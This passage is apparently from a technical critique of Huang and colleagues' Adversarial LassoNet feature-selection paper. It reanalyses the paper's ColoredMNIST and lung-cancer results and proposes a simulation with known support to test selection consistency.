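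Huang and colleagues assume that misleading features are often the ones most sensitive to small perturbations. In the linear theory, however, ℓ2 attacks make a variable like x₃ harder to exclude. At c = 0.45, the smallest effective Lasso penalty that excludes x₃ rises from zero to 0.45 under an attack equivalent to a ridge penalty of strength 0.1.

On six public data sets, with 50 inputs selected from each, the method is on average 1.4 percentage points more accurate than plain LassoNet over five random seeds. The gain is smaller in a separate comparison of values of α, where α = 0 corresponds to plain LassoNet. In that comparison, choosing α by validation accuracy improves test accuracy by about 0.5 points on average.

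### The ColoredMNIST and lung-cancer results

ColoredMNIST tests whether a model relies on a shortcut. The colour of each digit predicts its label in the training data, but this relationship changes in the test data. Huang and colleagues compare their method only with plain LassoNet here:

| Measure | LassoNet | Adversarial LassoNet |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training-like data | 84.6% | 85.5% |
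| Accuracy after the colour shift | 47.3% ± 4.9 | 51.7% ± 2.7 |
| Agreement between selected sets (Jaccard index) | 0.456 | 0.519 |

The reported 4.4 per cent gain in robustness is 4.4 percentage points, or 9 per cent of the baseline. If the ± values are standard deviations over the five default seeds, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is about −1.7 to 10.5 points, so the result is compatible with no gain. Both accuracies are also close to chance if this benchmark has two classes, as its usual version does.

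"Robustness" here means accuracy after the colour shift, since Huang and colleagues do not report accuracy under attack. These two accuracies can differ a lot. In the usual version, recolouring a digit with 100 bright pixels from red to green changes 200 input values by one each, which is a perturbation of Euclidean length about 14. A small ℓ2 perturbation therefore cannot easily change the colour, and a model trained against such perturbations might well rely on colour.

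The 6.3 per cent gain in reproducibility is a rise of 0.063 in the Jaccard index, which divides the number of inputs selected in both of two runs by the number selected in either. If both runs select the same number of inputs, they share about 68 per cent of their selected inputs instead of 63 per cent. Huang and colleagues give no margin of error for the index. Both methods discard about 97 per cent of the inputs, so the gain does not come from selecting many more inputs.

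The lung-cancer data contain only 87 samples, each with 1,264 measurements of scattered light. The abstract reports a 5.3 per cent gain in accuracy, but the main results show a gain of 4.3 points, from 72.1 to 76.4 per cent. These percentages match 101 and 107 correct classifications out of 140 across all runs, so the gain would amount to six more correct classifications. Sensitivity fell from 85.7 to 71.4 per cent, so the adversarial version missed twice as many positive cases, which is a serious drawback in a screening test.

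The adversarial version also selected 256 variables, compared with 119 for plain LassoNet. When Huang and colleagues matched the number of variables, the result depended strongly on that number:

| Variables selected | LassoNet accuracy | Adversarial LassoNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| About 120 | 72.1% | 52.9% |
| About 250 | 62.1% | 76.4% |

The paper describes the 19-point loss at 120 variables as slight underperformance. A user who chose between the methods by validation accuracy would have picked plain LassoNet, which scored 75.7 per cent to the adversarial version's 73.6. One of the tables also misreports plain LassoNet's specificity, which is 77.8 per cent in the main results but 58.6 per cent in the appendix. Only the lower figure fits its accuracy, which should lie between sensitivity and specificity. The data are too few and the results too uneven to support a claim that the adversary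 improves selection.

### What reproducible selection shows

A method that finds S with probability close to one must select the same inputs in almost every run. Low agreement between runs is therefore evidence against selection consistency, and sharing 68 per cent of the selected inputs is far from complete agreement. High agreement is much weaker evidence for consistency, because a method can make the same mistake every time, as the Lasso does at c = 0.55.

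The ColoredMNIST runs differ in their random starting points, so their agreement mainly measures how much the result depends on training. Because selection consistency concerns new samples, an index computed on fresh or resampled data would be more informative, though it still could not detect an irrelevant variable that is selected every time.

An attack could make runs agree more while making the selection worse. Hui Zou and Trevor Hastie showed in 2005 that adding a ridge penalty to the Lasso gives strongly correlated variables similar coefficients, so they tend to enter or leave the model together. If an attack had a similar effect, runs that previously picked different members of a correlated group would agree on the whole group, including its irrelevant members.

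ColoredMNIST also cannot be used to determine which inputs are correct. Each input is the brightness of one pixel in one colour and carries information about both the digit's shape and its colour, so there is no separate set of colour inputs that a good method should exclude.

A better test would generate outcomes from a chosen nonlinear function of, say, ten out of 1,000 inputs, so that the true support is known. Some of the irrelevant inputs would correlate with the relevant ones. Dinh and Ho's simulation of an adaptive penalty also had a known support of ten inputs, but with only 50 inputs in total and no adversary. To keep the correlations realistic, the experimenter could use real inputs, such as the lung-cancer measurements, and generate only the outcomes.

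The comparison should include plain LassoNet, a gradient penalty, and both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, with the same number of inputs selected in each case. Each run should use a new data set and a new starting point, and about 400 runs would be enough to estimate the probability of exact recovery to within five percentage points. The experiment should count selected decoys and missed relevant inputs separately, and also measure accuracy under attack. Repeating the test with corrupted training inputs would cover the second setting, for which the network theory gives no guarantee.

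The decoys should have correlations on both sides of the Lasso's limit, like x₃ at 0.45 and 0.55. If the effects are nearly linear, the linear theory predicts that ℓ2 attacks will bring in decoys at both values, but ℓ∞ attacks only at 0.55. This test could refute that prediction.
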